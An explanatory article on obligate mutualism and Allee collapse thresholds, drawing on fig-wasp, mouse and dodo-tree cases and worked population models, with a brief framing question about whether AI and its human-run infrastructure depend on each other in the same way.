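# Obligate mutualism and collapse thresholds: how to tell whether two dependent populations can fail together, and whether AI and its human-run infrastructure could

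## What obligate mutualism and Allee thresholds are

Fig trees and the small wasps that pollinate them cannot reproduce without each other. Biologists call this relationship an obligate mutualism because both populations gain from it and neither can last without it. Mathematical models of such pairs usually predict a threshold in numbers above which the two populations sustain each other and below which they die out, even if nothing else in their surroundings has changed. The Allee effect, a related and older idea named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, concerns a single population whose members do worse when there are few of them.

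A fig is a hollow container with tiny flowers lining its inner wall and one narrow opening, the ostiole. *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) describes how wasps breed inside it. A female carrying pollen uses wind and scent to find a receptive fig, then squeezes through the ostiole, often losing her wings and part of her antennae. She pollinates some of the flowers and lays her eggs, one to a flower. Flowers that receive pollen but no egg become seeds, while those that receive an egg swell into galls, which draw nutrients from the tree and feed the larvae. The mother dies inside the fig. When her brood matures, the males chew their way out of their own galls, bore into the females' galls, mate with them, and cut an exit hole through the wall of the fig. The young females gather pollen from the male flowers, which open at the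 same time, and leave through the hole. They must find another receptive fig during their very short adult lives.

The wasp carries the tree's pollen, and the tree houses and feeds the wasp's young. The tree loses some seeds, because a flower with a wasp in it produces none.

A fig species often relies on several related wasp species rather than just one, according to *Fine Structure and Optical Features of the Compound Eyes*, so the loss of one wasp species need not leave the tree without pollinators. *Making the most of your pollinators* reports that in about half of all fig species, wasps can develop on only one sex of tree. A wasp that enters a female fig pollinates it but leaves no offspring. The populations as wholes still depend on each other, because the trees need wasps to produce seeds and the wasps need figs to reproduce.

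### Growth rates and dependence

A population "cannot last without" its partner if its deaths would exceed its births once the partner was gone. The per-capita growth rate is births minus deaths, per individual, per unit of time. If a stand of 1,000 fig trees loses 20 trees and gains 30 young ones each year, its per-capita growth rate is (30 − 20)/1,000, or 0.01 a year, and it slowly grows. Without the wasps, births stop but deaths continue, so the rate falls to −0.02. Losing the wasps kills no trees directly, and at that rate half of the trees would still be standing after 34 years, but the population would eventually die out.

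*Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021), a review of nine decades of models, defines mutualism as an interaction in which two species benefit each other. The definition can be applied to any two populations. A partner is obligate if its per-capita growth rate is negative when the other is absent, so that it dies out alone. It is facultative if it benefits from the other but can persist without it. The terms describe each partner separately, so a pair can consist of one obligate and one facultative population. Obligate partners also differ in how much help they need. The imaginary fig trees need enough help from wasps to make up a deficit of 0.02 a year, while a short-lived insect population that halved every week would need much more.

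### The Allee effect in one population

The standard starting point in population biology is logistic growth, in which individuals do best when they are few. Each newcomer takes food or space from the rest, so the per-capita growth rate falls steadily as density (the number of individuals per unit area) rises, and reaches zero at a ceiling called the carrying capacity. Fadai and Simpson (2020), in *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family*, point out that this model implicitly assumes every population, however small, eventually thrives.

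Allee's experiments gave reason to doubt it. *Warder Clyde Allee* (Schmidt, 1957) recounts that by the 1930s he and his students had shown in many species that too little company does harm as well as too much. In *The Social Life of Animals*, Allee (1938) called the harms of too little company the "ill effects of undercrowding". One of his tests used goldfish and colloidal silver, a suspension of fine metal particles that is poisonous to them. He put ten fish together in one litre of it and ten others each alone in a litre of the same strength, and repeated this seven times. All the fish died, but those in groups lived on average 325 minutes longer. Chemical analysis showed that this was because slime from the ten fish had brought almost all of the silver out of suspension, while a single fish had removed hardly any.

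That experiment is about the survival of individuals, and it does not show that a whole population would shrink once it became rare. Allee's field evidence for that is suggestive but not conclusive. Officials in colonial Africa who trapped tsetse flies in isolated strips of forest found that they did not need to catch the last ones, because below a certain level the remaining flies disappeared on their own. This resembles a threshold, though Allee gives no figure for it. His other well-known case is the heath hen, a grouse that survived into the twentieth century only on Martha's Vineyard. It numbered about 2,000 in 1916, crashed after a fire and a hard winter, recovered to 314 by 1920, and then dwindled despite wardens and a reserve until the last bird vanished in 1932. Inbreeding and a surplus of males, both of which can result from small numbers, probably played a part, but so did fires,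 cats, rats and disease. Small numbers did not prevent a nearby colony of laughing gulls from recovering from about twelve pairs to thousands once people stopped killing them. Allee concluded that the minimum differs from species to species.

Ecologists now use "Allee effect" to mean a fall in the per-capita growth rate as a population's density falls. *Estimating Allee Dynamics before They Can Be Observed*, a study of polar bears, draws the distinction that matters most here, between weak and strong effects. If the effect is weak, growth slows at low density but stays positive, so the population recovers slowly. If it is strong, growth turns negative below a critical density, called the Allee threshold, and a population that falls below it keeps shrinking. Common causes include failure to find mates and weaker defence against predators.

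A single equation is enough to show a strong Allee effect at work:

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population and dN/dt is its rate of change. The constant r scales that rate, A is the Allee threshold and K is the carrying capacity. With r = 0.1, A = 20 and K = 100, a population of 10 changes at a rate of 0.1 × 10 × (10/20 − 1) × (1 − 10/100) = 1 × (−0.5) × 0.9 = −0.45, so it loses 0.45 individuals per unit of time. A population of 50 changes at a rate of 5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, so it grows. Loss turns to gain at 20, where the first bracket is zero.

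Dividing by N turns these figures into per-capita rates, which makes it easy to compare the strong effect with its alternatives. Logistic growth lacks the first bracket altogether. The common textbook form of the weak effect has (1 + N/A) in its place. With the same three constants the rates are:

| Population | Logistic growth | Weak Allee effect | Strong Allee effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
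| 10 | 0.090 | 0.135 | −0.045 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | −0.020 | −0.140 | −0.100 |

The logistic column falls all the way down. The other two rise before they fall, and only the strong effect starts below zero.

An equilibrium is a population size that does not change, and the strong Allee effect has equilibria at 0, 20 and 100. The equilibrium at 100 is stable because a population slightly above it shrinks back and one slightly below it grows back. The equilibrium at 0 is also stable, since a few stray individuals soon die out. The equilibrium at 20 is unstable. A population of 19 loses about 0.08 per unit of time and a population of 21 gains about 0.08, and both changes speed up at first as the population moves away from 20. In practice no population would stay at 20 for long, so 20 matters as the boundary between populations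 that die out and populations that settle at 100.

There is a stable equilibrium on either side of that boundary, so the same conditions allow two lasting outcomes, and the starting size determines which one occurs. This property is called bistability. Suppose that a population of 100 suffers a bad winter. If 25 individuals survive, the equation predicts that the population will recover to 90 after about 25 units of time. If only 15 survive, it predicts a decline to a single individual after about 43 units, and eventually extinction.

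Fadai and Simpson note that modellers choose this equation mainly because it is simple, so its exact shape deserves little weight. Its threshold is an assumption, set by the parameter A. More detailed models can have the same structure. In *How Hives Collapse*, a model of honey bee colonies, a hive below a critical size cannot establish itself, while a larger one grows towards a stable size. Such thresholds are hard to measure in nature. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar* describes Allee effects as very poorly documented, chiefly because sparse animals are hard to find, which makes their survival and breeding hard to measure.

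### How two populations produce a threshold between them

In a mutualism, the threshold can arise from the dependence itself, even if neither population has an Allee effect of its own, so modelers don't have to add it as a separate assumption.

The fig wasp is a convenient example because it avoids one of the usual causes of an Allee threshold, the difficulty of finding a mate when numbers are low. A female mates inside the fig where she grew up, often with a brother. Suppose that neither wasps nor trees need others of their own species, except as parents. Suppose also that each population shrinks without the other, and that the help each receives grows with the number of its partners. When both are common, the help outweighs the losses and both grow. When both are rare, few wasps reach the figs, few seeds form, and fewer young trees replace the old ones. That leaves fewer receptive figs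 within the short distance a wasp can fly, so later generations of wasps are smaller still and pollinate even fewer figs.

Obligate mutualism can look like an Allee effect when only one partner is counted. Suppose the numbers of wasps and trees always rise and fall in proportion. Anyone who counted only the wasps would find that each wasp leaves fewer offspring when wasps are rare, and that below some number the wasps die out. This is the pattern of a strong Allee effect, although the cause is a shortage of trees. In most models, growth at high numbers is limited by how much the partners can help each other, since a fig has only so many flowers and a wasp can carry only so much pollen. When the models also include crowding within each population, they have a stable state with both partners abundant, a stable state with both extinct, and a boundary between them.

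Hale and Valdovinos found this arrangement in nearly all the models that allow stable coexistence and include at least one obligate partner. The models differed widely in their detail and in the organisms they were based on, which makes the result more credible than if it came from a single equation. But it is still a result about models, most of which assume that individuals mix evenly and that no newcomers arrive from elsewhere. Wasps arriving steadily from the next valley could save a population that these models predict would die out.

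Real pairs do not stay in proportion, so the boundary between survival and collapse depends on the sizes of both populations, unlike the threshold for a single population. A very large obligate population can still be doomed if its partner is too scarce to support it and cannot recover in time. Counting only the large population would not reveal this.

A mutualism normally has such a threshold only if at least one partner cannot live alone and the benefit it receives is large enough to sustain it. If both partners are facultative, each can recover from low numbers by itself, so there is normally no threshold between survival and extinction. Some more intricate models still have a threshold in this case, but it separates sparse coexistence from dense coexistence. If both partners are obligate and the benefit is too weak to cover their losses even at its maximum, they die out from any starting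 point.

### The question about AI

AI systems today rely on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and people benefit from the systems' work. If the human part of this arrangement shrank, would AI systems and their hardware face a threshold of this kind, and which side of it are they on now?

An answer takes several steps, and the first five are the same for wasps as for data centres:

1. Establish which partner depends on which, by asking what happens to each when the other is gone.
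2. Write the growth of both populations as equations and find where growth turns into decline.
3. Identify the kind of threshold, because the remedy depends on which population is too scarce.
4. Follow a partner's gradual decline and see whether the collapse is sudden and whether it can be reversed.
5. Test the prediction on living populations in the laboratory.
6. Measure how much human labour AI systems and their hardware still need.
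7. Decide from that measurement whether a threshold exists for AI, and which side of it AI is on.

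## Establishing which partner depends on which

A population's dependence on a partner can be tested by removing the partner, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the population's per-capita growth rate falls below zero. The test needs to be repeated with the roles swapped because the two results can differ.

The sign of the new growth rate determines whether a population is obligate, regardless of the size of the drop. Imagine a shrub whose growth rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01 a year when its pollinator disappears, because it can still fertilise some of its own flowers. The shrub is facultative, since 1,000 shrubs still become 1,010 a year later. The growth rate of the imaginary fig trees in the previous section fell by less, from 0.01 to −0.02, but they are obligate because the new rate is negative.

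Ecologists can rarely remove every pollinator from a forest on purpose, so much of the evidence about whole populations comes from unplanned events such as droughts, storms and extinctions. These events usually change other conditions too, which makes it harder to tell what caused the result.

### How fast a population declines alone

Two populations can both be obligate and yet die out at very different speeds. If a population of N₀ individuals has a constant loss rate d (deaths minus any remaining births, per individual per year), the number left after t years is

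N(t) = N₀e^(−dt)

and the time it takes to fall to a single individual is ln(N₀)/d. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. At a loss rate of 0.1 a year, 1,000 individuals therefore take 69 years to fall to one, and at 2 a year they take about three and a half. A rate of 2 may look impossible, since no population can lose more than all its members. But the rate applies at each moment to whatever number is left, and after a year at that rate about 135 of the 1,000 remain.

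The table also includes the imaginary fig trees, at 0.02 a year, and an insect population that halves every week, a rate of about 36 a year.

| Loss rate per year | Time to halve | Time from 1,000 to 1 | Left of 1,000 after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 345 years | 942 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 69 years | 741 |
| 2 | 4 months | 3.5 years | 2 or 3 |
| 36 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 0 |

A three-year study would almost certainly detect the losses in the bottom two rows but could easily miss those in the top row. In a plot of 50 trees, a loss rate of 0.02 means one death a year, and trees die at that rate in healthy forests too. A dependent population that declines this slowly can therefore look independent. Counting the young as well as the adults avoids this mistake, because a population that produces no young is shrinking even if its adults look healthy.

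*Land use history and population dynamics of free-standing figs* gives figures for a decline of this kind on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The study followed 119 fig trees of two species in one part of the island from 1973 to 2011. More than 70 percent of one species and more than 90 percent of the other died, at average rates of 3.2 and 6.1 percent a year, and only one young tree established itself. Across the whole island, the death rates were about 2.0 and 1.3 percent a year, which is normal for tropical trees. Both species were still declining, so the island-wide death rates alone would not have revealed the problem. The figs were growing in a maturing forest, and the case does not involve a lost pollinator, so it is a guide only to how slow such a decline can be.

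The deaths on the island also came unevenly. Between 1981 and 1985, a period that included a severe drought, 18 of the 65 trees of the faster-declining species died. The times in the table are rough because they use a constant loss rate, which averages over good and bad years. They are also too long for animals that all die at about the same age, because the equation predicts that a few individuals will far outlive the rest.

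### Fig wasps after a drought and after a hurricane

Early in 1998, a drought linked to El Niño, a recurrent warming of the eastern Pacific, struck northern Borneo. Ecologists there count less than 100 millimetres of rain in 30 days as a drought. At Miri, 30 kilometres from Lambir Hills National Park, the 30-day total stayed below 10 millimetres for more than two months.

The ecologist Rhett Harrison was already keeping records of the park's fig trees. *Repercussions of El Niño* (Harrison 2000) explained that most adult female fig wasps live less than a day, so their populations need an almost unbroken supply of new figs. During the drought the trees lost their leaves and started no new figs for about two months, roughly twice a wasp's lifespan from egg to death. Wasps that emerged from the old figs found no new ones to enter. *Drought and the consequences of El Niño in Borneo* (Harrison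 2001) reported that the pollinators died out locally in every dioecious fig species under observation (those with separate trees for rearing wasps and for making seeds).

Most of those trees were still alive. Several of the species were very common around the park, but their numbers made no difference because the drought had stopped all of them at once. For the purposes of the test, then, a partner is absent when its help disappears, even if the partner itself is still there. A count of fig trees would not have revealed the loss.

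The drought showed the wasps' dependence on figs about as clearly as an unplanned event can. It may have killed some wasps directly, but a population that breeds only in figs could not have survived two wasp lifetimes without them.

The trees' dependence on the wasps is harder to see. Fig trees shed unpollinated figs, so these trees made no seeds until the wasps came back. But the drought also killed trees directly. Harrison found that yearly mortality among the understorey figs rose from 8.45 percent in 1995–1997 to 17.98 percent in 1998, so a count of survivors would mix deaths from drought with the effect of losing the wasps. The ordinary death rate is a better guide to that effect. If 1,000 such trees lose 8.45 percent of their number each year and no young trees replace them, about 840 are left after two years and about half after eight. A population that needs wasps to reproduce could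 therefore last for years without them.

That gave the wasps time to return, and they returned slowly. Harrison checked eight dioecious species:

| Date | Species with wasps again |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | 1 of 8 |
| April 1999 | 3 of 8 |
| May 2000 | 6 of 8 |

The record for one of the remaining two species was uncertain. The other was *Ficus cereicarpa*, whose pollinator probably lives only in northern Borneo. Harrison could not tell whether that wasp was extinct or dispersed poorly.

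A hurricane in Florida had a much milder outcome. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew stripped the strangler fig *Ficus aurea* of all its leaves and fruits and many of its branches, and its wasp presumably died out locally. *Hurricane Andrew and a Florida fig pollination mutualism* (Bronstein and Hossaert-McKey, 1995) reports that within five months, both flowering and the number of wasps entering the figs had nearly returned to pre-storm levels.

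They offered two explanations, the fig's unusual flowering and the wasps' ability to travel further than biologists had assumed. In most fig species, all the figs on a tree develop in step. On *Ficus aurea* they sometimes do not, which could let wasps move from old figs to new ones on the same tree. But Bronstein and Patel had studied that possibility in 1992, in work summarised in BIO5 Institute's *Judith Bronstein*, and found that the necessary overlap was always very rare. The flowering pattern may still have helped by giving wasps from elsewhere longer to find a suitable fig.

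Arrival from elsewhere also fits the contrast with Borneo. Harrison thought the Florida wasps came from outside the storm's path. The 1998 drought covered all of northern Borneo, so the nearest surviving wasps may have been in the south of the island or in the few wetter places that escaped the worst of it, such as Belalong in Brunei. Even at Lambir, the strangler figs did better than the dioecious ones. In one strangler, *Ficus benjamina*, wasps pollinated at least a tenth of every crop after the drought. Harrison could not tell whether a few trees had kept producing figs or wasps had flown in from far away, as the wasps of similar figs in Panama do.

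Recovery also depends on the trees, because newly arrived wasps need figs to enter. Trees often bear no fruit in the months after a tropical storm. *Effects of climate change on a mutualistic coastal species* describes an exception in Taiwan, where every Mearns fig tree began producing figs along with new leaves after Typhoon Morakot. The trees in Borneo stopped producing figs during the drought, which broke the cycle.

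Newcomers also make the removal test easy to misread. The Florida wasps were about as numerous six months after the storm as before it, so someone who compared only those two counts might have concluded that they can do without figs. The count has to exclude newcomers, because an obligate local population can reappear each time it dies out, as long as another survives within reach.

### House mice after people left St Kilda

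St Kilda is a group of islands far off the west coast of Scotland. By 1930 only 36 people lived there. They asked the government to evacuate them and left at the end of August, leaving two kinds of mouse behind. The house mouse, which had lived in and around their homes, died out, but the field mouse survived.

Sources disagree about how long the house mouse lasted. Recently Extinct Species' *Mus musculus muralis Barrett-Hamilton, 1899* dates the last record to August 1931, a year after the evacuation. The University of St Andrews, which has a specimen in its museum, says the mouse survived for eight years. With an illustrative starting population of 1,000 mice, extinction within one year would need a per-capita loss rate of about 7 per year, and extinction within eight years a rate of about 0.9. Either rate is far too fast for a population that could live independently of people.

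Both sources attribute the extinction to the loss of the food that the mice had got from people, and there is no sign that people needed the mice. The dependence therefore ran one way, so the pair was not a mutualism. The removal test still works on it, because the test requires only a population and something that the population may depend on. The field mice had another source of food. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* concerns their diet, much of which is unrelated to human settlement.

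Lack of food may not be the whole explanation. Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice*, which draws on research by the zoologist R. J. Berry, suggests that field mice moved into the house mice's habitat once the people had gone and kept them from breeding. House mice can live without people when they have no rivals. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* gives a density of 104 mice per hectare in the coastal grass of uninhabited Antipodes Island, which had no other rodents. But outside their original range, house mice tend to live only alongside people, according to *Pests or prey?*, a study of a Norse settlement in Orkney.

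Under both explanations, the house mouse population shrank after people left. The explanations differ on what the people had provided, which might have been food, shelter from competitors, or both. This difference matters for predictions about other islands. If competition was decisive, the same mice could have survived without people on an island with no field mice, and their dependence on people was obligate on St Kilda only because field mice lived there too. A population's growth rate without its partner depends on what else is in its environment, so anyone who calls the population obligate should describe those conditions.

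### The tree that did not need the dodo

The tambalacoque is a long-lived tree found only on Mauritius, also the home of the dodo, a large flightless bird that died out in the seventeenth century. In the 1970s some botanists believed that only 13 of the trees were left, all about 300 years old. In 1977 the American ornithologist Stanley Temple proposed that the dodo's extinction explained the lack of younger trees. He argued that the seed, which lies inside a thick, hard pit, could sprout only after a dodo had swallowed it and worn the pit down in its gizzard, the muscular stomach in which birds grind their food.

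The numbers made this plausible. A population of 1,000 trees that produced no young and lost about 1.4% of its trees each year would fall to 13 in 300 years. The trees would have been obligate mutualists throughout, even though the population would have looked healthy for most of that time.

Temple used turkeys as a substitute for the extinct dodo. Atlas Obscura's *The Scientific Squabble Over the Dodo Tree* recounts that he force-fed them fresh seeds, planted the ten that came through, and saw three germinate. He thought these might be the first to germinate since the dodo's extinction. But he planted no uneaten seeds for comparison, so the result shows that some seeds survive a gizzard, not that the gizzard helped. Three out of ten or more might have sprouted anyway.

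The count of trees was wrong too. *Sideroxylon grandiflorum*, a profile of the species, cites two specialists in the region's ecology, Wendy Strahm and Anthony Cheke, who put the number at a few hundred and concluded that the tree had germinated since the dodo died out. Earlier observers had missed the young trees because they look like those of related species. A signatory of a 1984 reply to Temple recalled in an article on Potomitan, a website about Creole culture, that a government nursery on Mauritius had dozens of thriving young tambalacoques in 1977.

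A single tree younger than the dodo's extinction refutes the claim that the seeds cannot sprout without dodos, but it does not show that the wild population would grow without them. Nursery staff protect seedlings from animals and weeds, and the tree did become rare in the wild. However, people brought pigs, crab-eating macaques and foreign plants to the island, and these may have caused the decline. Rarity after a partner's extinction is therefore weak evidence of dependence, because whatever removed the partner may have brought other harms with it.

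The tambalacoque may still have benefited from large animals that ate its fruit. The Natural History Museum's *Extinctions on the island of the dodo are pushing plants towards extinction* reports that the fruit-eating animals of Mauritius are now about half the size they used to be, and that plants with large seeds have only one or two species left to spread them. The evidence against Temple leaves open the possibility that dodos raised the tree's population growth rate but were not needed to keep it above zero. In that case, the tree's dependence on the dodo would have been facultative.

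An abundant partner can also hide possible substitutes. *Pollination changes after hurricane in Caribbean* (Arantes, 2024) describes two species of heliconia, a tropical flowering plant, that had a single pollinator, a hummingbird called the purple-throated carib. Hurricane Maria killed so many of these birds that other visitors could reach the flowers. Before the storm, the carib's abundance had kept those visitors away, so anyone watching the plants would have seen only the carib and might have inferred that the plants could not survive without it. Counts of seeds and seedlings are needed to tell whether the newcomers pollinate well enough to sustain the plants.

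How broadly one defines the partner also matters. The heliconias may be able to do without the carib but not without birds. The same goes for fig trees that have several species of wasp.

### Placing a pair

Once the test has been run in both directions, the two signs place a mutualism in one of three groups.

| Pairing | First partner's growth rate alone | Second partner's growth rate alone | Example |
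|---|---|---|---|
| Both obligate | negative | negative | fig trees and all their wasps |
| One obligate | negative | positive | an orchid that only one bee can pollinate, and a bee that feeds at many flowers |
| Neither obligate | positive | positive | a shrub that can fertilise itself, and the same bee |

The orchid, the shrub and the bee are imaginary. The fig trees and wasps belong in the first row even though the wasps would die out within weeks and the trees would take decades or longer. Writing the loss rates next to the signs is useful because the equations in the next section need numbers to turn dependence into a threshold.

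Classifying a real pair starts with the partner that lives and breeds faster, because its response will show first. Observers confirm that the help it received has stopped and that nothing else has replaced it, then count its births and deaths, leaving out arrivals. For the slower partner, the number of adults will be a poor guide for years, so observers look for young that began life after the loss. If there are none, and there were some before the loss, the partner's growth rate has probably turned negative. If there are a few, observers compare them with the deaths over the same period, because a population can shrink while it is still reproducing.

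The partner also has to be removed completely. A scarce partner may still give some help, or it may give none, as when plants grow too sparse to attract pollinators, so the growth rate with a scarce partner can't be taken as the rate without one.

Often only one of the two answers is available. Dodos are extinct, so nobody can test how they would have fared without the tambalacoque. A missing answer is not evidence of independence. If one partner is known to be obligate and nothing is known about the other, the pair belongs in one of the first two rows, and deciding which requires testing the second partner.

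## Writing the model and finding the threshold

A population's growth rate without its partner shows whether it is obligate. The number of partners it needs also depends on how much help a given number of partners provides and how much crowding slows its growth. A pair of equations, one for each population, combines all three.

### Benefits in proportion to the partner's numbers

The simplest assumption is that twice as many wasps do twice as much for each tree. If N₁ and N₂ are the densities of the two populations, this gives

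dN₁/dt = N₁(r + βN₂ − sN₁)

dN₂/dt = N₂(r + βN₁ − sN₂)

The bracket in each equation is the per-capita growth rate. It starts from r, the rate for a rare population with no partner, which is negative if the population is obligate. In the first equation, the partner adds βN₂ and crowding within the population subtracts sN₁. In the second, the partner adds βN₁ and crowding subtracts sN₂. Both populations have the same constants to keep the arithmetic short.

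G. F. Gause and A. A. Witt published equations of this type in 1935. They took the standard equations for two competing species and made the effect of each on the other positive. Hale and Valdovinos call this the first model of mutualism. The model covered only facultative partners, and theoretical work then paused for nearly 40 years. In 1978 the ecologists John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher extended the model to obligate partners, in effect by letting r be negative.

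Suppose r = −0.1, s = 0.01 and β = 0.05, and both populations have the same density N. Each then has a per-capita growth rate of −0.1 + 0.05N − 0.01N, or −0.1 + 0.04N, which is zero at N = 2.5. Both populations die out if they start below this density and grow ever faster if they start above it. A pair that starts at a density of 5 reaches infinite density after about seven units of time.

If β is only 0.005, the growth rate is −0.1 − 0.005N, which is negative at every density, so the pair dies out whatever its starting densities. Vandermeer and Boucher found that obligate pairs in this model either die out because the benefit is weaker than the crowding, or have a threshold with extinction below it and unlimited growth above it because the benefit is stronger. Facultative partners with weak benefits reach a stable density. With r = 0.1 and β = 0.005, each settles at 20, twice the density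 it would reach alone.

No real population grows without limit. Gause and Witt knew this, and remarked that laboratory cultures suggested the benefit should weaken as populations grow. The ecologist Robert May later called the model's unlimited growth a "silly solution". Vandermeer and Boucher defended it because it at least shows that the pair persists. That defence is fair if the only question is whether a pair survives, but the model gives no density at which the survivors settle, so we can't tell how far they could fall before they were in danger. Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006) point out in *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism* that with any one set of constants, these equations can produce stable coexistence or a threshold, but not both.

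### A benefit with a ceiling

The missing ingredient is a limit on how much partners can help. One source of such a limit is the time that each act of help takes. Suppose that a bee finds aN flowers per unit of time spent searching, where N is the density of flowers, and then spends a time T on each. Every unit of searching therefore comes with aNT units of handling, and the bee's visits per unit of total time are

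aN/(1 + aNT)

When flowers are scarce, doubling them almost doubles the visits. When they are plentiful, the bee spends nearly all its time on flowers it has already found, and its visits level off at 1/T. In the late 1980s the ecologist David Wright built this limit into a model of mutualism. His equations, in a slightly tidier notation, are

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(rᵢ + bNⱼ/(h + Nⱼ) − sNᵢ)

Here i stands for the population in question and j for its partner, so the line describes both populations at once.

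| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| rᵢ | per-capita growth rate of a rare population with no partner | −0.1 if obligate |
| b | the most that partners can add to the growth rate | 0.5 |
| h | the partner density that provides half of that maximum | 10 |
| s | the loss of growth rate for each unit of the population's own density | 0.01 |

In the bee's case, b is the value of one visit divided by T, and h is 1/(aT). The values are illustrative and do not come from a real pair. For an obligate population, d stands for −r, so d = 0.1 is the loss rate from the previous section.

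The model needs the crowding term as well as the ceiling on benefits. The ceiling limits the growth rate to b − d, or 0.4, but a population that kept growing at that rate would increase without limit. Because of crowding, the density cannot stay above (b − d)/s, or 40, even with an unlimited supply of partners.

The model does not use the carrying capacity K from logistic growth because K gives nonsense for an obligate population. For a population that can live alone, K is r/s. García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions*, discuss this flaw, which the ecologist Richard Levins had noticed. The logistic equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). With r = −0.1, K = 50 and N = 60, it gives −0.1 × 60 × (−0.2) = 1.2, so a population that cannot survive alone grows once it is overcrowded.

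A well-known model that A. M. Dean published in 1983 has a similar problem. In Dean's model, partners raise each other's carrying capacity, which starts out negative for an obligate population and passes through zero as its partner becomes more common. The equations divide by the carrying capacity, so they break down at ordinary densities. Graves and colleagues found that Dean's diagrams for obligate partners were ecologically sensible but did not follow from his equations. Adding the benefit to the growth rate instead avoids the problem. Graves and colleagues also argue that this approach fits some real partnerships better, since photosynthesis in plants such as soybean rises and then levels off as their nitrogen-fixing microbes become more abundant.

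### The critical partner density

When an obligate population is rare, crowding hardly affects it, and its fate depends on its partner's density alone. With the values in the table:

| Partner density | Benefit | Growth rate of the rare obligate population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.045 | −0.055 |
| 2.5 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 30 | 0.375 | 0.275 |

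The rate changes sign where the benefit exactly covers the losses, that is, where bNⱼ/(h + Nⱼ) = d. Solving for Nⱼ gives the critical partner density:

Nⱼ = dh/(b − d)

Here it is 0.1 × 10/0.4 = 2.5. The formula applies only if b is greater than d, because otherwise no number of partners could cover the losses.

The critical density also rises steeply with the rate at which a population declines alone. It is 6.7 at d = 0.2 and 40 at d = 0.4, so doubling the loss rate multiplies the number of partners needed by six. The increase is this large because the partners are already providing most of the benefit they can.

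### Two obligate partners

The critical partner density is calculated by taking the partner's density as given. When both partners are obligate, each one's density depends on the other's, so the equations have to be solved together. The usual way to do this is to draw a graph with N₁ on the horizontal axis and N₂ on the vertical axis, so that each point is a pair of densities.

The nullcline of the first population is the curve of points at which that population neither grows nor shrinks. Setting its bracket to zero and solving for N₁ gives

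N₁ = (bN₂/(h + N₂) − d)/s

This curve starts on the vertical axis at N₂ = 2.5, the critical partner density. It passes through (15, 10) and (27.5, 30), then rises more and more steeply towards a vertical line at N₁ = 40. The first population grows to the left of the curve, where it has more help than it needs, and shrinks to the right, where it is too crowded for the help it gets.

The second population's nullcline is the mirror image. It starts on the horizontal axis at N₁ = 2.5, rises through (10, 15) and (30, 27.5), and levels off towards N₂ = 40. The second population grows below this curve and shrinks above it.

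Equilibria with both populations present lie where the two curves cross. Because the populations have the same constants, they must have equal densities at any crossing. If the first were rarer than the second, it would be giving less help than it received, and the second population would have to be the rarer one, which is a contradiction. So N₁ and N₂ can both be written as N, and an equilibrium needs

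−d + bN/(h + N) − sN = 0

Multiplying by h + N and collecting terms turns this into a quadratic equation:

sN² + (sh + d − b)N + dh = 0

With the values in the table, the equilibrium equation is 0.01N² − 0.3N + 1 = 0, and its solutions are N = 3.8 and N = 26.2. The growth rates at other densities where the two populations are equal show what kind of equilibrium each solution is.

| Density of each population | Per-capita growth rate |
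|---|---|
| 2 | −0.037 |
| 3 | −0.015 |
| 3.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.033 |
| 26.2 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.025 |

Pairs near 26.2 return to it from either side, so that equilibrium is stable, while pairs near 3.8 move away from it. If each population starts at 5, both reach 25 after about 48 units of time. If each starts at 3, both fall to 1 after about 30 units and keep falling. The pattern matches that of a strong Allee effect in a single population, except that each population in this model is harmed by its partner's rarity and not by its own.

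The threshold of 3.8 is higher than the critical partner density of 2.5 because of crowding. Without crowding, the two would be equal. When both populations are at a density of 3, each has enough partners to sustain a *rare* population, but crowding adds 0.03 to each one's losses, which then total 0.13 and exceed the benefit of 0.115.

Mathematicians call the equilibrium at 3.8 a saddle, because it repels in one direction and attracts in another. The populations move away from it if both rise or fall together, but drift back if one rises slightly and the other falls by the right amount. The starting points that lead exactly to the saddle form a curve through it, the separatrix, which divides the graph into a region of survival and a region of extinction. When the two populations have unequal densities, the threshold is this curve rather than the single number 3.8.

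Suppose the first population has a loss rate of only 0.02 when alone, as a long-lived tree might, and the second has a loss rate of 0.2, with everything else unchanged. The saddle moves to 8.2 of the first and 2.6 of the second, and the stable equilibrium moves to 29.8 and 17.4. The population that declines slowly has to be more numerous at the saddle because its partner needs much more help.

### How strong the benefit has to be

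The quadratic has no real solution if the benefit is too weak. Then the nullclines never cross, and two obligate partners die out from any starting point. For the solutions to be real and positive, b must exceed d + sh, and

(b − d − sh)² ≥ 4dsh

Taking the square root of both sides and rearranging gives

b ≥ d + sh + 2√(dsh)

The right-hand side is a perfect square, so the condition for coexistence is

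b ≥ (√d + √(sh))²

With d = 0.1 and sh = 0.1, the minimum is 0.4, so the maximum benefit has to be at least four times the loss rate. A benefit of just over 0.1 would be enough to save a rare population that had unlimited partners. The rest is needed to keep partners abundant. Each population needs a dense partner to receive most of the available benefit, but a dense partner is crowded and needs more help itself.

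| b | Critical partner density | Threshold for equal densities | Stable density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 26.2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 37.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 78.7 |

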